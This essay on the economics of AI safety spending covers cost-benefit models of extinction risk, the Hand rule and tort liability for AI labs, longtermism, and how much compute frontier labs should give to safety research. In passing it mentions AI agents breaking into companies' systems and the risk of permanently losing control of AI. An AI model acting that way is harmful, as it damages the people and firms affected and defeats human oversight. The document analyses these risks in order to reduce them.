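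The simulations use the same equation, so a corrected average would be below 8.1 percent and more than a third of the runs would give zero. The rough figure of 1.8 percent would also fall. Lashkari rewrites that calculation in dollars in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, as 0.01 times $100,000, or $1,000 per person. If the $1,000 has to cover ten years, that is $100 per person each year, or $34 billion a year for the whole country, about 0.1 percent of GDP.

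### Other ways to reach a figure

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by asking how much a particular budget would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Gilson puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $310 billion for one year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. Ten years of spending would have to lower the chance by about 0.09 points, for instance from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. A reduction of that size looks possible, and the required reduction would be smaller if the calculation included lives outside the US, but nobody has shown that the spending would achieve it.

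In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also apply standard cost-benefit analysis to AI, as well as to nuclear war and pandemics. They conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing all three. They were responding to longtermists, who think the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They object that one prominent longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government can't impose. They think ordinary concern for present citizens already justifies a large increase in spending.

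One extension of Jones's model adds a modest concern for strangers, estimated from existing foreign aid budgets. People in the model divide their income between their own consumption, AI safety and aid that saves lives abroad. Since AI safety would protect people abroad too, the rough estimate of how much to spend on it rises from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. The doubling is more informative than the 4 percent figure, which depends on Jones's starting estimate of 1.8 percent.

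Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a different question in *The Economics of p(doom)* (p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI ends in human extinction) and get much larger numbers. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to accept AI that does every valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. If the AI shares human goals and stays open to correction, the economy could grow by 30 percent a year. If it doesn't, people die out, either at once or decades later, whereas Jones's model has only a single moment of danger.

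The planner's answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Under one common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent in exchange for 30 percent growth. Under a slightly more cautious assumption, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer, and the limit falls to 0.28 percent. Both figures use the same growth rate and the same 3 percent discount on future welfare, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about extra wealth.

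They also calculate what perfect safety would be worth. Under the first assumption, which gives the lower value, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, consumption would return to its starting level after about seven years. Even to remove a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of a later failure, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption.

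These figures are upper limits on a budget. The model has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness parameter, so it can't estimate how much safety a given sum would buy. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting colossally in alignment research, but this follows only if research could remove a good part of the danger, which they assume.

All of these estimates concern what people should be willing to pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what the United States has actually paid to prevent another event that could kill everyone, an asteroid strike. By her generous estimate, the country has spent $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. She guesses that this lowered the chance of a strike wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That works out to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5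 million benchmark she takes from Jones. If Americans valued protection from AI at $0.75 million per life, spending $310 billion a year on it would have to lower the risk by about 0.12 percentage points each year to be worthwhile.

Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low asteroid defence budget. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, which would undermine using the value of a statistical life here. Or they may care a lot about extinction but find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 poll 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent opposed it. A low budget is weak evidence of what people value if few of them know the budget or the odds.

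### The bill in dollars, and who owes it

The 8 percent average from Jones's simulations comes to about $2.5 trillion a year, since 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, paying 1 percent of GDP would take the entire revenue of nine or ten companies of Anthropic's size, and paying 8 percent would take the revenue of more than 75. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, but they couldn't cover 8 percent either.

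If the right total is anywhere near these figures, most of the money has to come from taxpayers or from a tax on chips, which Jones mentions. Even if the labs could afford all of it, the total wouldn't determine how much each of them owes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society should spend $100 billion a year. Split equally, that would cost each American about $300. If the split depended on how much danger each payer creates, a few companies would pay most of it. If it depended on who profits, their shareholders and chip suppliers would pay too. All three plans raise the same total and buy the same safety, so a cost-benefit calculation can't show which one to use.

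The social optimum can also be too low a standard for a lab. In the published baseline, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP and accepts a remaining 0.67 percent chance that everyone dies, because reducing it further would cost more than it was worth. Under Hansson's rule, a lab that causes that risk would still have to justify it to the people exposed.

The difference is greatest when the best amount to spend is zero. Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. If the spending would achieve nothing, society should keep the money. But a lab can also hold back its own next model.

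### Can anyone use these numbers?

Critics object that the effectiveness of spending is a guess. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, puts two question marks beside the assumption that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. He adds that the costs were well defined for Covid, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. The simulations are Jones's best answer, because they cover almost every level of effectiveness and large spending is still optimal in most runs. But they draw effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99 percent, which is also a guess. Only about 15 percent of the draws fall below the level at which optimal spending in the published baseline drops to zero, and a pessimist about alignment would put many more there.

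The parameter is also hard to estimate because it concerns a sum that nobody will ever spend. Researchers have some idea of what a $10 million project can achieve, but none of what $31 trillion would. They might be better able to judge whether the next $1 billion would lower the risk by enough to pay for itself, though that is still difficult. Counting only the American population, $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 3.4 million.

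The risk estimates are also uncertain. Lashkari quotes critics who say that people worried about extinction designed and framed the questions in the survey of AI researchers. If the true risk is well below the survey's medians, the corrected version of the model implies that society should spend little or nothing.

Another objection is that nobody could spend 1 percent of US GDP well on this in the near future. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate, based on grant databases, that the world spent a little over $100 million in the previous year on reducing existential risk from AI. One percent of US GDP is about 3,000 times as much, though grant databases probably leave out most of what labs spend internally. At $1 million a year for each researcher, including compute, that money would fund 310,000 researchers. Glass.ai's search found 373 people working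 full time on safety at four leading labs.

This is a good reason not to spend $310 billion next year. Jones's model omits it by assuming that money works equally well however fast spending grows. But the eventual target could still be right, and a country that expects to need many more researchers should start paying to train them. In slides from August 2025, Jones also calls it straightforward to justify a smaller sum of $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, though even that is far more than the field could absorb at once.

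The sums look less strange if mitigation includes more than research. The column suggests the money might also pay for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties on controlling AI. In slides, Jones asks whether developers should slow down, or build narrow systems for purposes such as medical research. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so society can't really choose its safety spending separately from its pace of development.

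In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, which he doesn't expect to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, most of the cost of safety would be the products and growth that people go without. Jones's model doesn't calculate that loss because it treats income as fixed, but one could still count it as part of the spending, as Jones does with Covid, where most of the 4 percent was lost output.

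On this reading, the 1 percent of GDP includes the economic cost of a slowdown as well as spending on alignment research. If a slowdown cost the economy $250 billion a year and research cost $60 billion, society would be spending the full $310 billion, and less than a fifth of it would go to researchers.

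## Does the threshold change when the harm could be catastrophic?

A lab can't work out how much care it owes against a particular danger from a spending total for the whole of society. For ordinary accidents, courts decide how much care is owed, and American judges have a well-known formula for it. The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals case about a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944, two men working from a tug carelessly retied the barge's ropes at a Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

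Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He accepted that an attendant must sometimes go ashore.

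The table applies the formula to two harms. Each has a 1 percent chance of happening, which a precaution would reduce to zero. The larger harm is roughly the cost of a million deaths at a $10 million value of a statistical life.

| | Limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Most that the precaution can cost and still be owed | $1 million | $100 billion |
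| Expected loss to a firm worth $1 trillion | $1 million | $10 billion |

The amount owed grows in proportion to the harm, so the rule still works when the harm is very large. But the result can depend on how a court groups the precautions. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use. Economists usually compare the cost of each further precaution with the harm it prevents. Suppose a lab could halve the risk of the $10 trillion harm for $20 billion and remove the rest for another $90 billion. Together the two steps cost $110 billion and prevent an expected $100 billion of harm, so a court that considered only the full package would excuse the lab from both. But the lab clearly owes the first step, which prevents $50 billion of expected harm for $20 billion.

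### A firm can lose only what it has

The last row of the table shows where the rule stops working as an incentive. A firm worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, however much damage it does. It could pay for the limited harm in full, so its own interest matches the public's. In the catastrophic case it has only a tenth of the public's reason to take care. A precaution costing $30 billion would be a bargain for society, but it would cost the shareholders $20 billion more than it saved them. (Anthropic, at around $1.3 trillion, is worth slightly more than this firm.)

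The firm also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe less severe if it would go bankrupt either way. Suppose better containment would shrink the possible harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion but leave its probability at 1%. That would be worth $80 billion to the public and nothing to the shareholders, because either disaster would make their shares worthless. Even the tug's owner in Hand's case had some protection of this kind, since its liability was limited to a fixed fund.

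The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to restore the incentive. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His Noema article *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, bankrupting its developer and exhausting any plausible insurance.

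Weil wants two changes to the law. The first is strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already must. US law generally requires victims to prove negligence, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The second is for courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation for victims' losses, in near misses, which are smaller harms that a developer can pay for and that are linked to the catastrophic risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

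In the example, the firm's expected loss is $90 billion too small. If the firm has a 30 percent chance of causing a near miss, a punitive award of $300 billion would make up the difference. If the chance is only 5 percent, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the firm again couldn't pay. So the proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to give any warning.

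A more awkward objection is that developers might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A lab could train its models not to commit the particular break-ins that get it sued, without making them any easier to control. Weil grants this in a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing the award largely on how closely the smaller harm correlates with the catastrophic risk, so that a lab gains little by suppressing only the warning signs. Courts would need an estimate of that correlation, and no one has a reliable one yet.

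Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects that view. By February 2026, Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Insurance raises the money available to victims, but no insurer could cover a harm of $10 trillion.

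None of this changes what the firm owes morally, because Hand's formula contains the size of the injury, not the size of the defendant.

### What catastrophe adds

One reason to owe more is that a catastrophe may be irreversible. Suppose a failure would cost the world $300 billion a year. If people could repair it in two years, the total loss would be about $600 billion, and removing a 1 percent chance of the failure would be worth $6 billion. If nobody could ever repair it, the total loss would be $10 trillion at a 3 percent annual discount rate, and removing the same chance would be worth $100 billion.

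An extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake. By contrast, Hand reviewed thirteen earlier cases about unattended vessels, the oldest from 1843, before deciding about the Anna C, and harbour owners had a century of accidents to learn from. Growiec and Prettner apply this concern about irreversible mistakes to an AI that takes over with good goals but can't be corrected later. The planner in their model would accept at most about a 1.2 percent chance that such a system kills everyone after 50 years, even if it made the economy grow by 30 percent a year until then.

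Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everybody. With eight billion people alive, the second war would kill only 80 million more than the first, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse because nobody would be left to have descendants.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) builds on this idea and defends the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for this view on the grounds that an enormous number of people could live in the future and that the importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. The earlier invented programme, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million for $1 billion,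 saves 8,000 lives in expectation if only people alive now count. If 800 billion more people would live were there no extinction, and they count too, it saves over 800,000 lives at about $1,240 each, less than the cost per life saved of GiveWell's cheapest programme.

On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, it matters that people's lives go well, but not that more people come to exist. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper accepts that extinction would be much less bad on this view, but argues that the far future could still matter most because people can affect it in ways other than preventing extinction. For example, an AI that kept humanity alive but permanently miserable would be terrible on this view too.

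In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that even if future lives count equally, the case for putting extinction first relies on a particular assumption about future population and fails in standard population models. A donor convinced by Parfit therefore still has to compare alignment research with other work that has lasting benefits.

Catastrophe may also deserve extra weight because the same loss hurts more when people have less left. Martin and Pindyck (2015) illustrate this in *Averting Catastrophes* with a formula that sets welfare at −1/C, where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Losing 10 percent of consumption lowers welfare from −1 to −1.11, and losing 90 percent lowers it to −10. The second loss is nine times as large but lowers welfare 81 times as much. People with these preferences would give up 8.3 percent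 of their consumption to remove a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent, although the expected loss is only 0.9 percent.

In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this reasoning can seem to require society to spend almost everything it has on prevention. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance of losing 99 percent, a 0.01 percent chance of losing 99.9 percent, and so on. Each further disaster is a tenth as likely and about ten times as damaging, so each adds about the same amount to the expected harm, and the total has no limit.

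Weitzman's result is a good warning against looking only at the most likely outcomes, but it isn't enough to set a budget. It depends on treating near-total loss as infinitely bad, but people accept small risks of death for ordinary sums of money. Martin and Pindyck have to assume that extreme losses are rarer than in Weitzman's model, because otherwise their own model has no finite answer.

The last reason is that a catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate. If a firm reasonably refuses to spend $2 million on removing a 1 percent chance of a $100 million harm, it can still pay the victims if the harm occurs. That leaves them roughly whole, which makes the refusal easier to justify to them. After an extinction the firm can't do this, so it has to provide whatever it owes the people it endangers beforehand, by making the system safer or by getting their agreement to the risk. A lab therefore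 can't defend spending little on precautions by promising to pay for the damage later, and passing Hand's test isn't enough to show that it has treated people fairly.

### What keeps the amount down

People can't pay more than they have. If each American life is valued at $10 million, Hand's test would justify spending up to $34 trillion to remove a 1 percent chance that all Americans die, which is more than the country produces in a year. Hand's formula doesn't account for the fact that, when spending gets this large, each additional dollar spent on safety means giving up something people need more than what they gave up for the previous one.

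Preventing other catastrophes takes money from the same income. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60 percent to prevent both, because the first sacrifice makes them poorer. If preventing each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but society does best to prevent only one.

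Martin and Pindyck make rough estimates for seven dangers, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate disaster, but not AI. With moderate aversion to risk, people would give up 34 percent of consumption to prevent all seven, although the amounts they would give up to prevent each one alone sum to 46 percent. In that case, society should prevent all of them except the climate disaster and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it should prevent all of them, including the climate disaster, except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers speculative. Even so, a government can't set an AI safety budget of several percent of national income without checking what it also wants to spend on pandemics and nuclear weapons. The few billion dollars a lab might spend is too small a part of the economy to raise this problem.

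The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more surprising argument in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who think extinction is likely take this as a reason to value preventing it more. Thorstad shows that it can be the opposite. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and extinction has the same chance, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

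Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century is worth v. The expected value of the future is then four centuries if r is 20 percent and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v / r, or a twentieth of a century when r is 20 percent. The value is that low because humanity would probably die out soon even if it survived this century. A given absolute cut is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

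The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", and that the risk will drop sharply if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by one point would be worth ten centuries of human life, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Thorstad doubts the drop will happen. A drop seems more plausible for AI than for most dangers, because a reliable method of alignment might remove much of the risk for good. But Growiec and Prettner point out that advanced AI could also raise other extinction risks, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

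Thorstad's argument affects only the value of the distant future. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill eight billion people alive today, and that loss would be almost as great even if humanity had only a short future left. Someone who fully accepts his argument can still want far more spending on alignment research for the sake of those people. Thorstad says that reducing extinction risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common errors lowers the estimated value further.

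Martin and Pindyck seem to contradict Thorstad, because in their model background danger makes prevention more valuable. People would give up 33 percent of consumption to prevent one of the two disasters if it were the only one, but 40 percent if they faced the other too. The models differ because Martin and Pindyck assume the other disaster leaves people alive but poorer, so a second loss would hurt them more, while Thorstad assumes it leaves no survivors. A lab therefore has more reason to prevent an AI catastrophe if it thinks war or disease will probably impoverish humanity, but less reason to act for the sake of later generations if it expects war or disease to end humanity.

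Very small probabilities can justify almost anything if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant has a one in a trillion chance of allowing 100 billion billion future people to live. In expectation it saves 100 million lives, so it looks better than a programme certain to save a million. But no one can tell a one in a trillion chance from a one in a quadrillion chance, and that difference changes the expected number of lives saved a thousandfold. A lab could use the same arithmetic to justify racing ahead, by claiming that its next model has a tiny chance of creating a vast, happy future population.

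This problem is no reason to dismiss catastrophic AI risk, which many researchers put at several percent, or to reject small donations to a large effort. A $1,000 gift may change the risk by only one in a trillion, but a million such gifts would fund the $1 billion programme, whose benefits to living people can be estimated without considering the far future. Grants deserve distrust when the case for them depends entirely on the far future. The best opportunities may pass this test, but Greaves and Tarsney warn in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments don't show that society should invest in such work on a much larger scale. Governments also face the democratic limit on sacrifice that Shulman and Thornley describe.

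### Harms that people already suffer

Critics of spending on catastrophic risk can argue that AI is already hurting people, and that this harm can be documented rather than guessed at. A company can report when a model broke into its systems and what damage it did, and a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can show the decision. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's own prospectus discusses surveillance and economic disruption alongside existential risk.

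The better evidence matters mainly because it shows whether a precaution works. A developer can test a hiring tool before and after a fix and count the wrongful rejections. Uncertainty about the size of a risk doesn't by itself lower the amount owed. If a lab thinks the chance of the $10 trillion harm is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent, the average is still 1 percent, and removing the risk is still worth $100 billion. But if the precaution has only an even chance of working, its expected benefit falls to $50 billion. There is much more doubt about whether alignment research works than about whether a bias test does.

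Known victims also have a claim that possible victims lack, because they have already been harmed. This claim supports repairing present harms more than preventing new ones. Before a bias test, nobody knows which applicants the tool would reject, just as nobody knows who would die in an AI disaster. But if the disaster could kill everyone, it is easy to identify who is at risk, because everyone is, including every applicant.

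The developer's causal role is also usually clearer for present harms. When a model breaks into a company's systems, the model's developer can't plausibly blame its rivals. But several labs may contribute to a catastrophe, and each can say that another would have caused it anyway. This makes it harder to decide how much each lab should spend, but it doesn't reduce the total they should spend between them.

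A lab owes a remedy to people it has already hurt, whatever it spends on alignment. Anthropic's $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on economies and society, which Hindustan Times also reports, may be useful, but research isn't a remedy for someone who has lost a job. The lab also has a separate duty to prevent more harms of this kind, because Hand's test applies to each precaution and doesn't rank them. A barge owner who buys fire extinguishers still has to keep someone aboard, and a lab that finds both a bias test and a containment method worth their cost has to use both.

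Work on catastrophic risk and work on less severe harms compete for the money of a donor who caused neither. Some work helps with both, such as a method that stops AI agents from breaking into companies by making them respect the limits set for them. Such work deserves some preference when estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain.

Whether catastrophe raises the threshold, and by how much, depends on the moral view behind the duty:

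| Moral view | What happens to the threshold when the harm becomes catastrophic | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to living people | Rises in proportion, from $1 million to $100 billion in the worked cases | Income, and the cost of preventing other catastrophes |
| Expected harm, with aversion to extreme losses | Rises faster than the harm | Income, and how bad near-total loss really is |
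| Future people count and the risk will soon fall | Rises much further if the harm is extinction | Distrust of tiny probabilities, and what present people can fairly be asked to give |
| Future people count but the risk stays high | Rises, with little added for the far future | The short future that humanity can expect |
| Person-affecting view | Rises with the harm to people who live, with nothing added for those who never exist | Income |
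| Strong beneficence | Barely moves, because the payer already owes almost everything it can spare, but more of the money may go to alignment | Evidence that the research works |
| Risk creation | Rises with the danger, even beyond what the lab is worth | None from wealth, since a lab that can't afford enough safety must hold its model back |
| Benefit | Rises at most to the payer's gain | The size of the gain |
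| Commitment | Doesn't move | The terms of the promise |
| Repair of present harms | Doesn't move | The loss to the victims |

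## What share of its compute should a frontier lab give to safety?

On most of those moral views, a lab owes more as its models become more dangerous, but none of them implies a specific share of compute. Several groups have proposed rules that set one, but their numbers are hard to compare because each is a fraction of something different. Gan's economic model could put them on one scale, though it depends on a good deal of guesswork.

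### The proposed rules

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on big technology firms and government funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. They argue that the stakes are very high, that safety makes up only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, and that the open problems need dedicated research because training bigger models won't solve them. They also admit that technical work may not solve those problems in time.

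They don't derive the fraction. They describe it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which would be exactly right only if another third of the budget went to something else, such as products. If all the rest went to capability research, safety would get half as much as capabilities. The third also covers work such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for reducing bias, and defences against AI-enabled attacks, so a lab could meet the target with a fairly small amount of alignment research in the narrow sense. Because the rule concerns budgets, salaries count as well as chips.

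AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares of a lab's total compute, which the US government would enforce through outside auditors. In one example, a lab would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Safety would therefore get at least five sixths of the compute not used to serve customers. The customer minimum would do the most to slow AI development. It would let labs keep earning money but leave them little compute to build the next model, provided they don't train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

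The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capability research labelled as safety work. It would rise towards 25 percent once regulators saw that it produced safety progress without much capability progress. The group wrote the proposals in about a week, calls them tentative, and would prefer a system based directly on risk if governments could run one well.

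The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says today's automation of AI research doesn't yet justify encouraging labs to reallocate resources. It proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The government would encourage labs to move resources out of that research only "if a threshold is exceeded". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write guidelines in advance, including on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment.

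Under this plan, a lab could spend the resources on either safety and society's resilience or spreading existing AI more widely. It could therefore respond to a breach by serving more customers without doing any more safety research. Slowing the dangerous work would have some value, but nobody would learn from it how to make that work safe.

### How Gan models the choice

Gan considers one regulated lab during a "takeoff period", the time from the first AI that can do all of a lab's coding to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six. The lab divides its compute so that

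x + s + i = 1

where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed is

F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

where K is the lab's total compute and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level of capability. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models do better research. Because of the square root, halving the share for capability research slows progress by about 29 percent at any given level of capability and compute. If the lab did this for the whole period, it would finish in month 22 instead of month 18.

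Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

S′ = σ × y(s)

The multiplier y(s) is Gan's learning curve, with its square-root returns to safety compute. The constant σ, about 0.086 a month, sets how productive safety research is. The hazard, meaning the monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI if it hasn't happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger from each month spent at a given capability, and k(F) is the danger from each further gain. Knowledge shrinks both by the same proportion. With 5 percent of compute on safety, the lab learns enough to halve the danger about every eight months. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is

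P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Gan also has to estimate how much customers lose when compute is taken from them. He assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers give up their least valuable uses first. Cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent takes away 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, or about two months of service over the 18. His main results assume this cut, which raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of all compute. Learning then goes 36 percent faster, the danger halves about every six months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

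### Early spending

The lab can lower the risk further with the same sacrifice by making more of it early. In the best schedule Gan found for customer-funded safety, the lab starts by giving safety over a third of its compute, then cuts that share in steps to 5 percent by the time it is halfway through the capability gains. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent. If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

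Early knowledge is more valuable because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, since the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips to offer. "Early" is a little misleading, though, because progress is slow at first and, by Gan's formulas, capability reaches its halfway point around month 15. A much simpler plan, which spends about a quarter of compute on safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, gives 52 percent.

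The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because most of the extra time they gain comes while models are still fairly weak. Later time is worth more, it argues, because the risk is higher and smarter AI can help with alignment. In Gan's model, shifting safety's share relative to customers' towards the end of the takeoff period could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over that period. The experiment in which nine Claude agents outdid two human researchers suggests this might happen, although the problem they worked on had a clear score. A lab that expects its models to become excellent alignment researchers therefore has a reason to save some compute for them.

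### The proposals on one scale

Gan doesn't test the one-third rule or the AI Futures Project's minimums, but his formulas can be applied to both. The first three rows of the table are his own results, and the last three are calculations from his equations. The AI Futures row uses that group's assumption that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

| Allocation | Safety, share of all compute | Capability research | Customers | Delay in finishing | Chance of catastrophe if 75% at full speed | If 25% at full speed |
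|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 50% | 45% | None | 75% | 25% |
| Customers give up 11.5% of services, constant share | 14.8% | 50% | 35.2% | None | 58% | 16% |
| Same sacrifice, spent early | Over a third, falling to 5% | 50% | The rest | None | 51% | 14% |
| A third of research compute, taken from customers | 25% | 50% | 25% | None | 46% | 12% |
| A third of research compute, taken from capability research | 18.3% | 36.7% | 45% | 1.8 months | 47% | 12% |
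| AI Futures Project minimums | 25% | 5% | 70% | About 10 months | 19% | 4% |

A third of research compute is 25 percent of all compute in the row where the lab takes compute from customers, which makes the research total bigger, and 18.3 percent in the other row. Both versions reduce risk by almost the same amount. In the first, customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their service during the takeoff period. In the second, they would wait just under two months for the finished system.

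The last row does far better than the others, even though it gives safety no more compute than the first version of the one-third rule. The difference comes from cutting capability research to a tenth of its full-speed share, which gives safety researchers much more time before the most dangerous models arrive. The slowdown also reduces the lab's lead over its rivals. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. The minimums stay within that limit only because some of the safety research speeds up capabilities. Without that effect, the delay would be about 15 months.

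All of these percentages come from an assumed scenario in a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked the output himself. He says the percentages are what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, not estimates. Nobody has measured σ, for example. Gan derives it from the 40 percent risk that he assumes would remain after a 12-month pause, which is one group's guess about a different policy. Assuming 50 percent instead raises the chance of catastrophe under the best customer-funded schedule from 51 percent to 58 percent, and assuming 30 percent lowers it to 43 percent.

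Larger changes to the assumptions make the safety share almost irrelevant. When Gan keeps the underlying danger fixed and makes safety research a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98 percent, and giving 14.5 percent of compute to safety lowers it only to 97 percent. If the danger continues at its final rate after the takeoff period, and only knowledge reduces it, the chance with the same share is 99 percent. The order of the rows is therefore more useful than their numbers, but even the order depends on safety research working reasonably well.

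### Customers or capability research?

Gan set out mainly to find which of the two should give up compute for safety. At the 14.8 percent allocation, taking one further percentage point from capability research delays the finish by about three days. It also reduces the danger 25 percent more than taking the point from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. (If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, this advantage would disappear, because the extra months at each level would add more danger than the extra knowledge removed.)

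However, taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends. If most of those chips can serve customers, the delay harms customers a lot, and taking compute from them now does less harm. If few can, perhaps because the lab built its data centres for training, capability research should give up compute too. The recommendation changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of all the lab's compute after the takeoff period.

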